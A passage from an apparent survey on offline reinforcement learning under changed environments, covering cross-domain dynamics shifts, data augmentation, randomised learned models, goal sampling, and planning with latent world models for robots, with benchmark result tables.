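Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, keep all the source data but make the backup more cautious. Their method, DROCO, trains several dynamics models on the target log. Target transitions get an ordinary backup. For a source transition, each model predicts a next state s′_j that the target environment might have produced, and the backup becomes

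Q(s, a) ← r + γ · [V(s′) − β · (V(s′) − min_j V(s′_j))]

If the recorded next state has a value of 0.9 and the models predict states with values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, the bracket equals 0.5 with β = 1 and 0.7 with β = 0.5. With β = 1, the recorded next state is not used, so the source log supplies only states, actions and rewards, and models trained on a small target log supply the next states. Qiao and colleagues prove that the values are only slightly too high if the models are accurate, but acknowledge that accurate models are hard to train on limited target data. They therefore let β vary by task and use a loss that reduces the influence of very large errors.

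### Results under changed dynamics

Qiao and colleagues tested seven methods on 16 combinations of simulated robot and data quality. Only the source robots had a restricted range of joint movement. The averages below, calculated from their totals, use a scale on which 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert performance.

| Method | Treatment of source data | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DROCO | Cautious backup | 69.1 |
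| OTDF | Filter | 60.6 |
| IGDF | Filter | 60.3 |
| IQL | Pooled without correction | 57.8 |
| DARA | Reward correction | 57.7 |
| CQL | Pooled without correction | 49.4 |
| BOSA | Limits on actions and transitions | 48.4 |

DROCO had the best score in nine of the 16 cases. On average, the reward correction did no better than pooling the two logs and running IQL, and the filters added less than three points. The choice of base offline RL method can matter more, since IQL and CQL differ by eight points on the same pooled data.

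Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ODRL*, used a wider benchmark and also found that simple pooling, which treats both environments as one, often did well. The benchmark covers walking robots, mazes and a robot hand, with friction and gravity between a tenth and five times their usual values, restricted joints and altered limbs. Target logs contain only 5,000 transitions for the robots and the hand, and 10,000 for the mazes. In the main experiments, the agent could interact with at least one of the two environments. No method did best throughout. The method that led on walking robots failed on the hand, and none achieved a meaningful return in the mazes, where the layout of the walls changed.

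Other results from the benchmark suggest that transfer is hard to predict. A better source dataset did not reliably produce a better policy, and a larger change in dynamics did not always make the task harder. Performance in the source environment did not reliably predict performance in the target. A team that cannot run trials in the target environment therefore cannot rely on tests in the source environment to choose between methods.

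A policy that works well in the target environment may do worse if that environment changes after the log is recorded. Qiao and colleagues trained a hopper with IGDF, then restricted its joints during testing. With the full target log, the score fell by 18%, 41% and 72% as the restriction became more severe. With a tenth of the log, it fell by 56%, 77% and 87%. They attribute the larger drops to overfitting, because a small log represents the target dynamics less accurately.

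DROCO's cautious approach also helped here. Mildly restricting a running robot's joints reduced DROCO's score by 19%, while both filters' scores fell by more than half. Mildly changing the robot's limb size reduced DROCO's score by 42%, compared with 62% for OTDF and 79% for IGDF. Qiao and colleagues suggest that DROCO's score fell further with altered limbs because its source data included restricted joints but no changes in body shape.

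## Creating variety without a simulator: augmentation and learned models

The first workshop may have only its own log, with no simulator and no recordings from the oiled bench. Engineers can still create variety by altering the recordings, varying the predictions of a model trained on them, or changing the goals the policy is trained to reach. Each approach adds an assumption about how new environments will differ from the recorded one, because a log from one workshop contains no evidence about those differences.

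### When an altered recording is still correct

*Data augmentation* adds altered copies of recorded examples to the training data. A copy is correct if the altered situation obeys the same physics and earns the same reward. If g is the change to the state and h the matching change to the action, the requirement is

T(g(s′) | g(s), h(a)) = T(s′ | s, a) and r(g(s), h(a)) = r(s, a)

The best action in the altered state is then the altered version of the best action in the original state.

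Cropping a camera image by a few pixels shifts the part and the marked spot by the same amount. A recorded command such as "move 5 cm forward" remains correct, but a command to move to a specific position on the bench does not. If each pixel covers 2 mm, a shift of four pixels trains the policy to aim 8 mm off. Recolouring the image doesn't change the correct push unless that push depends on colour, as it would if red parts belonged in one corner and blue parts in another.

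Mirroring an image turns a push to the left into a push to the right, so the recorded action must be mirrored too. Even then, an arm whose elbow bends only one way may be unable to make the mirrored movement. Rotating the whole scene is safe on a level bench but not on a sloping one, where gravity makes pushing uphill different from pushing downhill.

Corrado and Hanna (2023), in *Understanding when Dynamics-Invariant Data Augmentations Benefit Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Updates*, studied data augmentations that respect the physics of tasks with rare rewards. Covering more states and actions often helped much more than adding rewarded examples, and using fewer augmented examples per update also helped substantially. They measured how much data the agents needed, not how well they performed in new environments.

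In *Synthetic Data Is Sufficient for Zero-Shot Visual Generalization from Offline Data*, Güzel and colleagues augment recorded camera images, then train a diffusion model on the results to generate more data in a compressed form. They report a significantly smaller generalisation gap on V-D4RL and Procgen without changing the offline RL algorithms. The order matters because a generator trained on the original images would mostly reproduce their limited variety.

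Moderate alterations can work better than strong ones. Lee and Hwang (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adaptive Augmentation for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, use an image generator to repaint what an agent sees, with a mask to protect the parts of the image that matter for the task. On a simulated walker, an intermediate amount of change worked best. The study is not about offline RL, but its method, like domain randomisation, requires choosing how much variation to introduce.

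### Pessimism that breaks a symmetry

Suppose the operators tried many kinds of push on the left half of the bench but only slow ones on the right. The bench is the same on both sides, so the task is symmetric, but a pessimistic method will rate fast pushes lower on the right because the data contains none there.

Weltevrede and colleagues study this effect with the two-joint arm described earlier, whose hand has to reach the centre of a circle. The shoulder sits at one of four points on the circle in training and at any point on it in testing. Rotating the whole scene doesn't change the correct joint torques, so an ideal policy treats every shoulder position alike.

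Their theorems concern a network that learns to reproduce a given set of pessimistic values in the training positions and then picks the highest-valued action in new ones. Let η be the largest amount by which any of these values falls below the true value, and δ the smallest lead of the best correct action over the best wrong one.

The first theorem applies to pessimistic values that are the same in all the training positions. If δ exceeds a threshold that depends on the network, the training states and the true values, then with high probability the policy is optimal in the new positions too, however large η is. The threshold rises with the distance between a new position and the nearest training position.

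According to the second theorem, much milder pessimism can fail if it breaks the symmetry. In the example behind the proof, an agent starts somewhere on a circle and has three actions. The first ends the episode with a reward of 1, and the other two do nothing. With γ = 0.9, the true values are 1, 0.9 and 0.9 everywhere. The network trains on these values instead:

| Starting position | First action | Second action | Third action |
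|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 90° | 1 | 0.9 − η | 0.9 |
| 180° | 1 | 0.9 − η | 0.9 − η |
| 270° | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 − η |

None of these values is too high, and the first action is best in every row. But the four rows lie on a circle when the second value is plotted against the third, and a network that learns this pattern will follow the circle between the training positions. At 45°, it gives the third action a value of about 0.9 + 0.21η, which exceeds 1 once η is above roughly 0.48, an overestimate produced by low values at the training positions. The agent then chooses an action that does nothing, stays in the same state, and repeats the choice forever. The proof needs a somewhat larger η because a real network follows the circle only approximately, so the "milder" pessimism cannot be arbitrarily mild.

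Both proofs have a gap when η is very large. They assume that pessimistic values are no larger in magnitude than the true ones, but a pessimistic value can be lower than the true value and still larger in magnitude, such as −1,000 when the true value is 1. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorems for strong pessimism.

In those experiments, a network of ordinary size learned symmetric or asymmetric values for the two-joint arm, where the highest possible return is about 1. With η = 1, both versions earned a perfect return in the training positions, but in new positions the symmetric version earned 0.99 and the asymmetric one 0.68. With η = 10, the symmetric version still earned 0.99 in new positions, while the asymmetric one fell to 0.23 and also did badly in the training positions.

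Weltevrede and colleagues constructed the symmetric version's values by subtracting η from the value of every wrong action, which required knowing beforehand which actions were wrong. Offline learners lack that knowledge. A larger η made the values more pessimistic but also widened the gap between the right action and the wrong ones, which probably explains why the return in new positions rose from 0.76 to 0.99 as η increased from 0.01 to 1.

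### The consistency loss

In offline RL, the values have to be learned from the log, which may have uneven coverage. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore also trained IQL and CQL on ten episodes from a single shoulder position and tested the policies at 100 random angles. The expert data came from a trained agent, and the suboptimal data came from the same agent with 60% of its actions replaced by random ones. The mixed data had five episodes of each.

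They compared two ways of using rotations of 90°. The usual one adds rotated copies to each training batch and trains as before. The other trains on the original data and adds a *consistency loss*, which penalises the network for responding differently to an observation o and its rotated copy g(o):

L = L_policy(o) + λ · ‖f(o) − f(g(o))‖²

Here f(o) is the network's output, a score for each possible action, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty pushes the two outputs to match, whether or not either is correct, so whatever the network learns from the recorded position carries over to the rotated ones.

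| Algorithm and data | No augmentation | Rotated training data | Output-consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| IQL, mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| IQL, suboptimal | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| CQL, expert | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| CQL, mixed | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| CQL, suboptimal | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

On the mixed data, all three IQL versions earned a perfect return in the recorded position, so testing only there would not have distinguished them. The consistency loss helped IQL most when the data contained poor actions. With CQL, it clearly helped only on expert data.

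Where the network applies the symmetry also matters. IQL trains separate networks for the values and the policy. Augmenting only the value network made almost no difference, because the policy still learned from unrotated observations and only the policy runs in the test. A consistency loss on the policy's last hidden layer scored 0.67 on the mixed data, about the same as training on rotated data. The output layer could still treat the rotated observations differently.

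The evidence comes from one small simulated task with an exact symmetry that the researchers knew beforehand. The theorems assume infinitely wide networks and perfect behaviour in training. Weltevrede and colleagues also chose λ using validation runs at other angles, so the tuning was not strictly offline. They did not test alterations that are not symmetries of the task, such as random noise. Applying a symmetry also cannot add new physics to the data, so rotating a recording of a dry bench does not show what would happen on a wet one.

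### Randomising a learned dynamics model

To vary the physics without a simulator, Ball and colleagues applied domain randomisation to a model learned from the log. Their method, Augmented World Models, builds on MOPO and has four steps:

1. Train several dynamics models on the log, each of which predicts the next state and the reward.
2. Start from recorded states and run the policy inside the models for one to five steps, with MOPO's penalty for uncertain predictions.
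3. For each recorded or generated transition, draw a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5 for every state variable, and multiply the change in that variable by it.
4. Train the policy on the altered transitions, with the factors z as an extra input.

The altered next state is

s + z · (s′ − s)

with a separate multiplication for each variable. If a push moved the part 10 cm in the log, the policy trains on slides of between 5 and 15 cm. Scaling the change worked better than scaling the whole next state. Scaling both the current and the next state, which resembles ordinary augmentation of observations, made performance under new dynamics worse than no augmentation.

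Unlike ordinary domain randomisation, the method draws a new, separate factor for each variable at every step. The resulting physics can be inconsistent, for example if a part's speed increases while the distance it covers shrinks. The method needs no knowledge of masses or friction, but it can only enlarge or reduce effects that the model already predicts. If parts never spin in the log, the predicted change in their angle is zero, and it stays zero whatever the factor. The oiled bench, where parts slide twice as far, would need a factor of 2, which is outside the training range.

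### Estimating the factors during a test

The policy expects z as an input, but nobody knows the right factors for a new environment. Ball and colleagues therefore estimate them while the policy runs. The policy starts with every factor set to 1. A simple linear model learns from the current episode how the state tends to change, and the estimate is the ratio

z = change predicted by the linear model / change predicted by the original model

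This needs neither rewards nor earlier trial episodes. The linear model became accurate within 100 steps, and the policy began to use its estimates after 300. Ball and colleagues limited the estimates to between 0.93 and 1.07, a much narrower range than the one used in training, so the policy would receive 1.07 if the true factor were 1.5.

They tested the method on the simulated cheetah and walker, using data from a single version of each robot. For the tests, they multiplied body mass and joint damping by factors from 0.25 to 1.75 for the cheetah and 0.5 to 1.5 for the walker. The table gives average returns over all combinations, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant gain.

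| Training data | Cheetah: MOPO | Cheetah: augmented model | Walker: MOPO | Walker: augmented model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,303 | 2,818* | 569 | 706 |
| Mixed | 3,447 | 3,948* | 946 | 1,317* |
| Medium | 2,954 | 2,967 | 1,477 | 1,614 |
| Medium and expert | 1,590 | 2,885* | 1,062 | 2,521* |

The method's average was higher in all eight cases and significantly higher in five. Most of the benefit seems to come from training on varied dynamics. On the cheetah's mixed data, estimating z instead of keeping every factor at 1 raised the policy's score by only about 80 points on average.

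The estimate helped a four-legged robot with one disabled leg. The return was 1,370 with MOPO, 1,572 with the default factors and 1,680 with the estimated ones. But when Ball and colleagues enlarged parts of the cheetah's body, the return was lower with the estimated factors (4,968) than with the default ones (5,194). They suggest that perhaps no set of factors could describe this change well, or that a linear model was too simple for it.

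### Later uses of learned models

More recent work with learned models has mainly tried to make generated data more accurate or more extensive, which does not automatically add new environments. *Synthetic Experience Replay* (2023) uses diffusion to produce extra transitions that closely match the distribution of the original log. This can improve training in the recorded environment, but it does not show the policy any new physics. *DAWM* (2025) generates longer sequences of states and rewards, fills in the missing actions with a second network, and trains IQL or a similar method on the result. *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if a generator trains only on trajectories from the source environment, its output keeps that environment's dynamics and the operators' habits.

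Generated sequences are usually short because prediction errors accumulate, a problem that *Beyond Static Datasets* (2026) also describes. To reach unfamiliar states despite this limit, Modhe and colleagues alter recorded states in directions that raise or lower the estimated value, then start the model from some of the altered states. They keep only those with moderate uncertainty, since very low uncertainty suggests a state much like the recorded ones and very high uncertainty suggests a bad prediction. They, too, test only in the original environment.

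A model can also run backwards, predicting which state and action could have led to a recorded state. Stoyanova and Tavakol (2025) use this approach in *Cross-Domain Generalization with Reverse Dynamics Models in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, CARI, extends the earlier ROMI by adding an encoding of the environment's dynamics. A backward model only adds new routes into recorded states, from which the log records what happened next, whereas a forward model may lead the policy out of the log towards a state with an overestimated value.

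The training data came from simulated robots with altered body masses, plus a tenth of the standard data from the target robot, so the test was not strictly zero-shot. Averaged over eight datasets, CARI scored 63.5 and ROMI 62.6, so the code added little. A forward version of ROMI scored 61.3, though it did much better than ROMI on one dataset and much worse on some others. DARA, which corrects the rewards instead of generating data, averages 36.8 in its published scores. Generating varied data apparently mattered more than the model's direction or the code.

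Learned models are also replacing simulators for real robots. Li (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, trains policies inside a model learned from offline data and uses disagreement between several predictors to estimate where the model is unreliable. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) uses recorded real-world trajectories to adapt a learned model to a legged robot's new conditions, then retrains the policy inside it. The second method relies on data from the target conditions instead of a wider training range, so it cannot prepare a robot for conditions nobody has recorded.

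### Varying the goals

A single log can also support training for many goals, because engineers can calculate new rewards for the recorded states. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, study policies that receive a description of the reward as an input. A network first summarises each state s as a list of d features, φ(s), which might capture speed or posture. A task is a list of weights z with total length 1, and its reward is

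R_z(s) = φ(s) · z

The policy trains on many different values of z. For a new task, the method calculates the matching z from the rewards of some sample states (5,120 in the experiments), without further training. "Zero-shot" here refers to a new reward in the same environment, with unchanged dynamics.

The standard approach draws z uniformly from all possible directions. Bendib and colleagues show that this makes most training tasks nearly useless when d is large. If one policy's return differs from another's only because they produce different features, the average variance of returns between policies, over random tasks, is

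(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d) / d

where the λs measure how much the policies' accumulated features vary in each direction. A robot's body limits what it can do, so extra features need not add real differences between policies. If the λs add up to 1, the variance is 0.02 with 50 features and 0.001 with 1,000. Smaller differences don't change which policy is best, but noise in training can hide them.

Their alternative derives the tasks from the log. It picks random stretches of recorded behaviour, adds up the discounted features along each stretch, and scales the total to length 1. The resulting z is the task on which that stretch would score highest. It then fits a probability distribution to these tasks and draws the training tasks from it. For the workshop, this would produce goals such as moving parts quickly to the left, instead of arbitrary combinations of features that no push can affect.

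Bendib and colleagues compared drawing tasks uniformly with drawing them from the log, using a simulated cheetah, walker and four-legged robot and several methods for learning the features. Drawing tasks from the log improved performance on the test tasks by about 20% on average. It was better in 13 of 15 comparisons and about equal in the other two. With 750 or 1,000 features, uniform sampling almost completely failed on the cheetah and walker, while sampling from the log remained fairly stable. Adding uniformly drawn tasks to those from the log generally lowered performance, most clearly on the cheetah and walker.

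The wider range of tasks therefore worked worse, much as the full range of engine strengths did in LunarLander. But the log limits which tasks the policy practises. If operators rarely lifted a part, few training tasks will reward lifting, even if the arm could do it. The method can also represent only rewards that are weighted sums of the learned features, and the experiments cover only movement tasks.

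## Planning with learned models in unseen environments

Offline training fixes how a policy will respond in a new environment. A planner instead uses a model, learned offline, to predict the result of each action, and chooses its actions during the test by comparing those predictions. Suppose the training log records operators pushing parts across a bench in one workshop, and the test takes place in a second workshop, on the same kind of bench but with a clamp in the middle. A cloned policy may push the part straight into the clamp, because the operators always pushed straight. A planner can predict the collision and look for a way round, provided the log shows what happens when a part meets an obstacle.

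This may transfer better because a new layout leaves most of the local physics unchanged. The part slides as far as before, and a clamp still stops it, even if the clamp has moved. Only the route has to change, and the planner computes a new one. This reasoning does not apply to the oiled bench, where every push has a different result and a model of the dry bench would be wrong almost everywhere.

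### The planning loop

Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, tested the idea with a method called PLDM, short for planning with a latent dynamics model. "Latent" means that the model predicts a compressed code for the scene instead of a full image. An encoder h turns the current observation into a code, and a predictor f estimates how actions change it:

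ẑ₀ = h(s₀)

ẑ_t = f(ẑ_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

Training minimises the squared distance between each predicted code ẑ_t and the code h(s_t) of the observation logged at that step. Each prediction starts from the previous one, so training includes some of the accumulated error that the planner will face. An encoder could reduce this loss to zero by giving every observation the same code, but such codes would be useless. PLDM therefore adds terms that require the codes to vary and a small network to recover the action from two successive codes. The log need not contain rewards or come from skilled operators.

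At test time, the agent receives an image of the goal, s_g, and repeats five steps:

1. Encode the current observation and the goal.
2. Sample many sequences of H actions and predict the codes that each would produce.
3. Give each sequence the cost ‖h(s_g) − ẑ₁‖ + … + ‖h(s_g) − ẑ_H‖.
4. Average the sequences into one plan, with the most weight on those with the lowest cost.
5. Carry out the first action, observe the result and plan again.

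Engineers call this loop model predictive control. A new task needs only a new cost function. For example, Sobal and colleagues reversed the sign of the cost and used the same model, without further training, to steer an agent away from a pursuer.

The horizon H has to be long enough for the planner to choose a detour. Suppose the goal is 2 units away behind a wall, and the planner minimises the sum of its distances from the goal at each step. Staying against the wall adds 2 per step, while going round it gives distances of 3, 4, 3, 1 and then 0. Over four steps, the total is 8 for staying and 11 for the detour, so the planner stays where it is. Over eight steps, the total for staying rises to 16, while the detour's is still 11.

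### Mazes with new walls

Sobal and colleagues compared PLDM with five methods that store a policy, using 23 datasets from two simulated navigation environments. GCBC and GCIQL are versions of behavioural cloning and IQL that take a goal as input. HIQL adds a second policy that sets intermediate goals, and CRL learns which goals are reachable from which states. HILP learns to encode states so that the distance between two codes matches the number of steps between the states, then trains a policy to move through the space of codes in any direction.

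The test of unseen environments used mazes on a four-by-four grid, in which the agent can accelerate a point in any direction. The training data covered 5, 10, 20 or 40 layouts but always totalled a million transitions, so the number of episodes per layout fell from 2,000 with 5 layouts to 250 with 40. All actions were random. This avoids a weakness of the Procgen sweep, in which the agent that supplied the data changed with the number of levels.

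PLDM generalised best to 40 new layouts, and it succeeded even after training on only five layouts, where the other methods failed. Sobal and colleagues grouped the test mazes by how many cells differed from the nearest of the five training layouts. As that number rose, the five policies got worse, and only PLDM still reached its goals consistently. Each group had only 25 attempts. All six methods succeeded at least 97% of the time when they trained and tested on one fixed maze, so the policies could learn the task itself.

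Five layouts are a tiny sample of the possible mazes. Open cells had to be connected and make up between 50% and 75% of the grid, and the percentage condition alone allows 38,506 layouts. A policy must learn how the right direction depends on the whole arrangement of walls, while PLDM only has to learn how the point moves in open space and what happens when it hits a wall. Five mazes contain thousands of examples of both. PLDM's predictor also suits this task because it is a small convolutional network that applies the same rule at every position, using only that position's surroundings. Some of PLDM's advantage may come from this design, and a larger network without it might memorise the training mazes.

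The task was easy in other ways too. The dynamics were deterministic, the moving object was a point, and the agent saw the whole maze from above. A robot with a camera on its arm would have to predict what lies behind an obstacle as well as the effects of its own movements. Sobal and colleagues acknowledge that the findings may not apply to physical robots.

### Where stored policies did better

PLDM came last in a familiar environment with good data. The second environment had two rooms joined by a door, and the agent had to reach a point in the other room. The table gives success rates with three million transitions, first from data in which about 35% of episodes passed through the door and then from data in which none did.

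| Method | Good data | No episodes through the door |
|---|---|---|
| HILP | 100% | 100% |
| HIQL | 96% | 26% |
| GCIQL | 94% | 22% |
| CRL | 89% | 15% |
| GCBC | 86% | 8% |
| PLDM | 80% | 34% |

Sobal and colleagues suggest that PLDM gains less from good trajectories because it uses them only to learn dynamics, whereas a policy can also learn from them which way to go. When no training episode passed through the door, PLDM did better than most of the other methods, but HILP still succeeded every time. HILP failed in the new mazes, so a method that joins up routes well in one layout may not do so in another.

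PLDM needed less data than the other methods, and reached a success rate of almost 50% with only a few thousand transitions. But it took 13.4 seconds to run a 200-step episode, compared with 0.12 seconds for GCIQL, which only runs its policy network once per step.

Newer planners have improved both success rates and planning time. In *FIRM-WM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report 99% success on a two-room task, against 89% for LeWM, another recent latent planner, and 88% against 70% on a task where a robot arm moves a cube. Their model also took between a twelfth and half of LeWM's planning time. The lower success rate in familiar settings therefore seems to come from particular models rather than from planning in general.

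### How planners fail

Prediction errors accumulate over a plan, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with its length. With ten choices per step, there are 100,000 sequences of five actions and ten billion sequences of ten. Planners therefore tend to use short horizons, but these undervalue detours when the extra steps fall within the horizon and the resulting reward falls beyond it.

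At test time, search also favours overestimates, as the maximum in the Bellman backup does during training. Researchers call this *model exploitation*. If the model misjudges the final distances of 100 equally good plans by random amounts with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the plan that looks best will seem about 2.5 cm better than it is. With 1,000 plans, the overestimate rises to about 3.2 cm, so a more thorough search finds larger errors.

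In the workshop, the log may contain no hard shoves near the edge of the bench. If the model wrongly predicts that such a shove leaves the part neatly in the corner, the planner will choose it because it appears faster than anything the operators did. Planning again after each action corrects many errors, but it can't help once the part has fallen on the floor. A simple protection, as in BCQ, is to consider only actions similar to the recorded ones.

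Wu and colleagues point out that a log contains only one future for each recorded moment, whereas the planner has to compare many actions that nobody took at that moment. Low prediction error on recorded actions is therefore weak evidence that the planner's comparisons are right.

*ATM* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how accurately a small network can recover the action from the change in the model's latent code. If two different actions change the code in the same way, the planner cannot choose between them. On three simulated tasks, this measure predicted planning success much better than the usual prediction loss did.

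The measure has to use real transitions because the predictor receives the action as an input and can leave a trace of it in its output. A decoder can then easily recover the action from the model's predictions but fail on real transitions. To detect this, Chen's group train one decoder on real transitions and another on predicted ones, then test each on both. Scores from these tests correctly ranked 98.8% of pairs of models whose success rates differed by more than five percentage points. A team could run this check on its own log, but checking a model on a new bench would require recordings from that bench.

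A planner with perfect predictions can still fail if its objective is misleading. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) notes that a planner moves towards its goal only if a smaller distance between codes means real progress. Two images of a part on opposite sides of a clamp may look almost the same, even though the route between the two positions is long. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) splits such routes by using a coarse model to propose intermediate codes and a finer model to plan how to reach them.

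### New positions and new shapes

Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, replaced the trained encoder with DINOv2, a large image network that others had trained on varied pictures. Their model learns only to predict how DINOv2's description of each image patch will change. They tested it in simulation, on familiar settings and on configurations absent from the training data. In one pair of tasks, an agent had to get through a door in a wall, and in the other it had to push an object into a target position. The rival models in the table also learned offline and planned at test time.

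| Model | Wall and door in familiar positions | New positions | Familiar object | New shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 96% | 82% | 90% | 34% |
| DreamerV3 | 100% | 76% | 30% | 18% |
| IRIS | 4% | 6% | 32% | 14% |

DINO-WM's success rate fell by 14 points when the door moved and by 56 when the object's shape changed. The two pushing tests used different training sets, so the second figure is approximate, but the contrast fits the argument about local physics. A door works the same way in any position, whereas a new shape touches the pusher at different points and turns differently. Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures to the difficulty of inferring a new object's physical properties from only four training shapes.

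Prediction remained a problem with diffusion models. Zhou and colleagues tried AVDC, a diffusion model that plans by generating a video of the task. Its images looked realistic, but objects made physically impossible jumps between frames. In a version that predicted the result of each action, the predictions drifted from the true outcome over longer sequences.

### New bodies and new worlds

Changing the robot alters the dynamics more than changing the layout does. *WestWorld* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) trained one model on data from 89 environments with many kinds of robot. The model uses joint positions and other sensor readings, but no images, along with a description of how the robot's parts connect. On three robots absent from the training data, its average error in predicting movements over 100 steps was 19% to 36% lower than that of the best competing model, though these robots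 had body structures similar to some in the training data. Leaving out the description of the body raised the error for a two-legged walker by 29%, which made the model worse than one of its competitors.

Better predictions for an unseen robot do not show that a planner could control it. The WestWorld control tests were not zero-shot, because the researchers first trained the model further on data from each target robot. A one-legged hopper then earned a return of 2,254, compared with 555 when the same model design was trained only on the hopper's data. A smaller version of the model, trained further on simulated data, also enabled a real four-legged robot to walk straight to a target. With the strongest competing model, the robot could not reliably stand up. Varied data from other robots gave the model a better starting point, but the results do not show that such data could replace data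 from the new robot.

For very long tasks, search at test time becomes impractical. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) therefore trained a policy in advance, inside their learned model, Dreamer 4. The model learned the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded play. Finding a diamond in the game takes an experienced player about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The policy was tested in 1,000 hour-long episodes, each in a newly generated world. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of episodes and an iron one in 29%, compared with 11% for a policy trained to imitate recorded play and built on a large pretrained vision-language model. It found diamonds in 0.7% of episodes, and no earlier agent had found any using only offline data.

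The same generator produced these new worlds, and the rules of the game did not change. Hafner and colleagues also tested a larger difference, using Minecraft's two other dimensions, the Nether and the End, which have their own landscapes and materials. They trained the model on video from all three dimensions but gave it the players' actions only for the ordinary one. They then scored its predictions of what actions do in the other two, with 0% for a model trained without any actions and 100% for one trained with all of them. It scored 76% on one measure of image accuracy and 80% on another. When they also left out the video of the Nether, predictions there were poor. The model could apply what it had learned about actions to a different-looking world, but only after seeing that world. For a workshop, this suggests that ordinary video of the new bench could be useful even if nobody recorded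 the commands sent to the arm.

### Planning on robots in new laboratories

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) applied latent planning to real robot arms. Its encoder learned from internet video. The researchers then trained a predictor, without rewards or task labels, on about 62 hours of robot-arm recordings from the Droid dataset, including failed attempts. They tested the system on the same type of arm in two laboratories that do not appear in Droid. They compared it with Octo, a policy pretrained on more than a million robot episodes and then trained by behavioural cloning on all of Droid. Each figure below covers 20 attempts, ten in each laboratory.

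| Task | V-JEPA 2 planner | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The planner did at least as well on every task, and usually much better. But the two systems had different encoders and different training data, so planning may not explain the whole difference. The pick-and-place tasks also came with images of two intermediate stages as well as the final goal, so the planner did not need a long search.

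The transfer was also not entirely automatic. The model had to infer from the image which way the arm's commands pointed, and it made mistakes when the base of the arm was out of view. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before choosing one that worked well. They also limited each sampled movement to about 13 cm, because larger ones were rare in the training data. In one test where the arm had to move 10 cm, the model rated a movement of about 5 cm as best. Such an error does little harm if the robot can observe the result and plan again.

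Each action took 16 seconds to plan. Planning took four minutes with Cosmos, a diffusion-based video generator, even though its search considered only a tenth as many candidates per round. A pick-and-place attempt of 18 actions would therefore need about five minutes of planning, or more than an hour with Cosmos. In the one laboratory used for the comparison, Cosmos reached the target position in 80% of attempts but never completed a pick-and-place task.

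An image of the finished task is often hard to supply. *Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lets the user describe the goal in words, and compares the description with the predicted future in a shared representation. In simulation, the planner solved 87% of 288 tasks with unseen instructions and visual signals, while ten policies that turn images and instructions directly into actions averaged 22%. In a second simulator, it completed all 70 attempts at tasks that required working out which object an instruction meant. The policy π0.5, a successor to the π0 model in the camera-swap experiment, completed 37. However, a system that used a leading vision-language model to find the object and a separate planner to move the arm did as well as *Grounded World Model*. Much of the advantage on those tasks may therefore come from understanding the instruction rather than from a learned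 model of the dynamics.

### Larger models

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the approach improves with model size. The team trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on 2.9 million episodes from 12 kinds of robot, then tested them in simulated kitchens absent from the training data. Abilities appeared in order of difficulty as training computation increased. Models could move the arm to a position after about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, carry an object after about 3 × 10²⁰, and get round an obstacle after between 10²¹ and 10²². No model could push an object towards a target before about 10²².

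When trained to predict only two steps from their own output, larger models were often no better than smaller ones at getting round an obstacle. Success rose steadily with computation only after a final stage of training with ten-step predictions and sharper images. Even then, models with fewer than 300 million parameters left the arm stuck on the wrong side of the obstacle, as in the example of the wall.

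On a real arm, with the same equipment as in Droid, the planner received a single image of the finished task.

| Model | Goal given as | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Image | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | Image | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| π0.5 | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| π0-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |

The planner did far better at grasping and lifting, but the policies did better at pick-and-place. Zholus and colleagues caution that the planner and the policies are not directly comparable, because they received different kinds of goal and different training. They suspect that the policies failed at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in Droid, where most recordings show pick-and-place. As in the two-room result, the policies did best on the task that their data covered most thoroughly. A planner given a goal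 image does not depend on word frequency, but if it has only the final image, it must find the whole sequence of grasping, carrying and releasing by search.

Larger models trained on the same recordings may not predict much better. The curves that Zholus and colleagues fitted to the prediction error suggest that the error is already close to the lowest level this data and method allow. They expect further progress to require more recordings and more varied ones, not just larger models.

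## Robots in new homes, objects and factories

Several groups have measured how much varied recordings help real robots in unfamiliar places. Nearly all of them trained their policies by imitation, and offline RL has played a smaller part. The usual policy is a *vision-language-action model*. It starts from a network pretrained on images and text from the web, and learns to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, give the standard objective, which is to maximise the average of

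log π(a_t, …, a_{t+H} | o_t, ℓ)

over a set of demonstrations. Here o_t is the current observation, ℓ is the instruction, and a_t to a_{t+H} are the recorded actions that followed. This is behavioural cloning with action chunks. It uses no value estimates, so overestimated values cannot arise and there is nothing for pessimism to correct.

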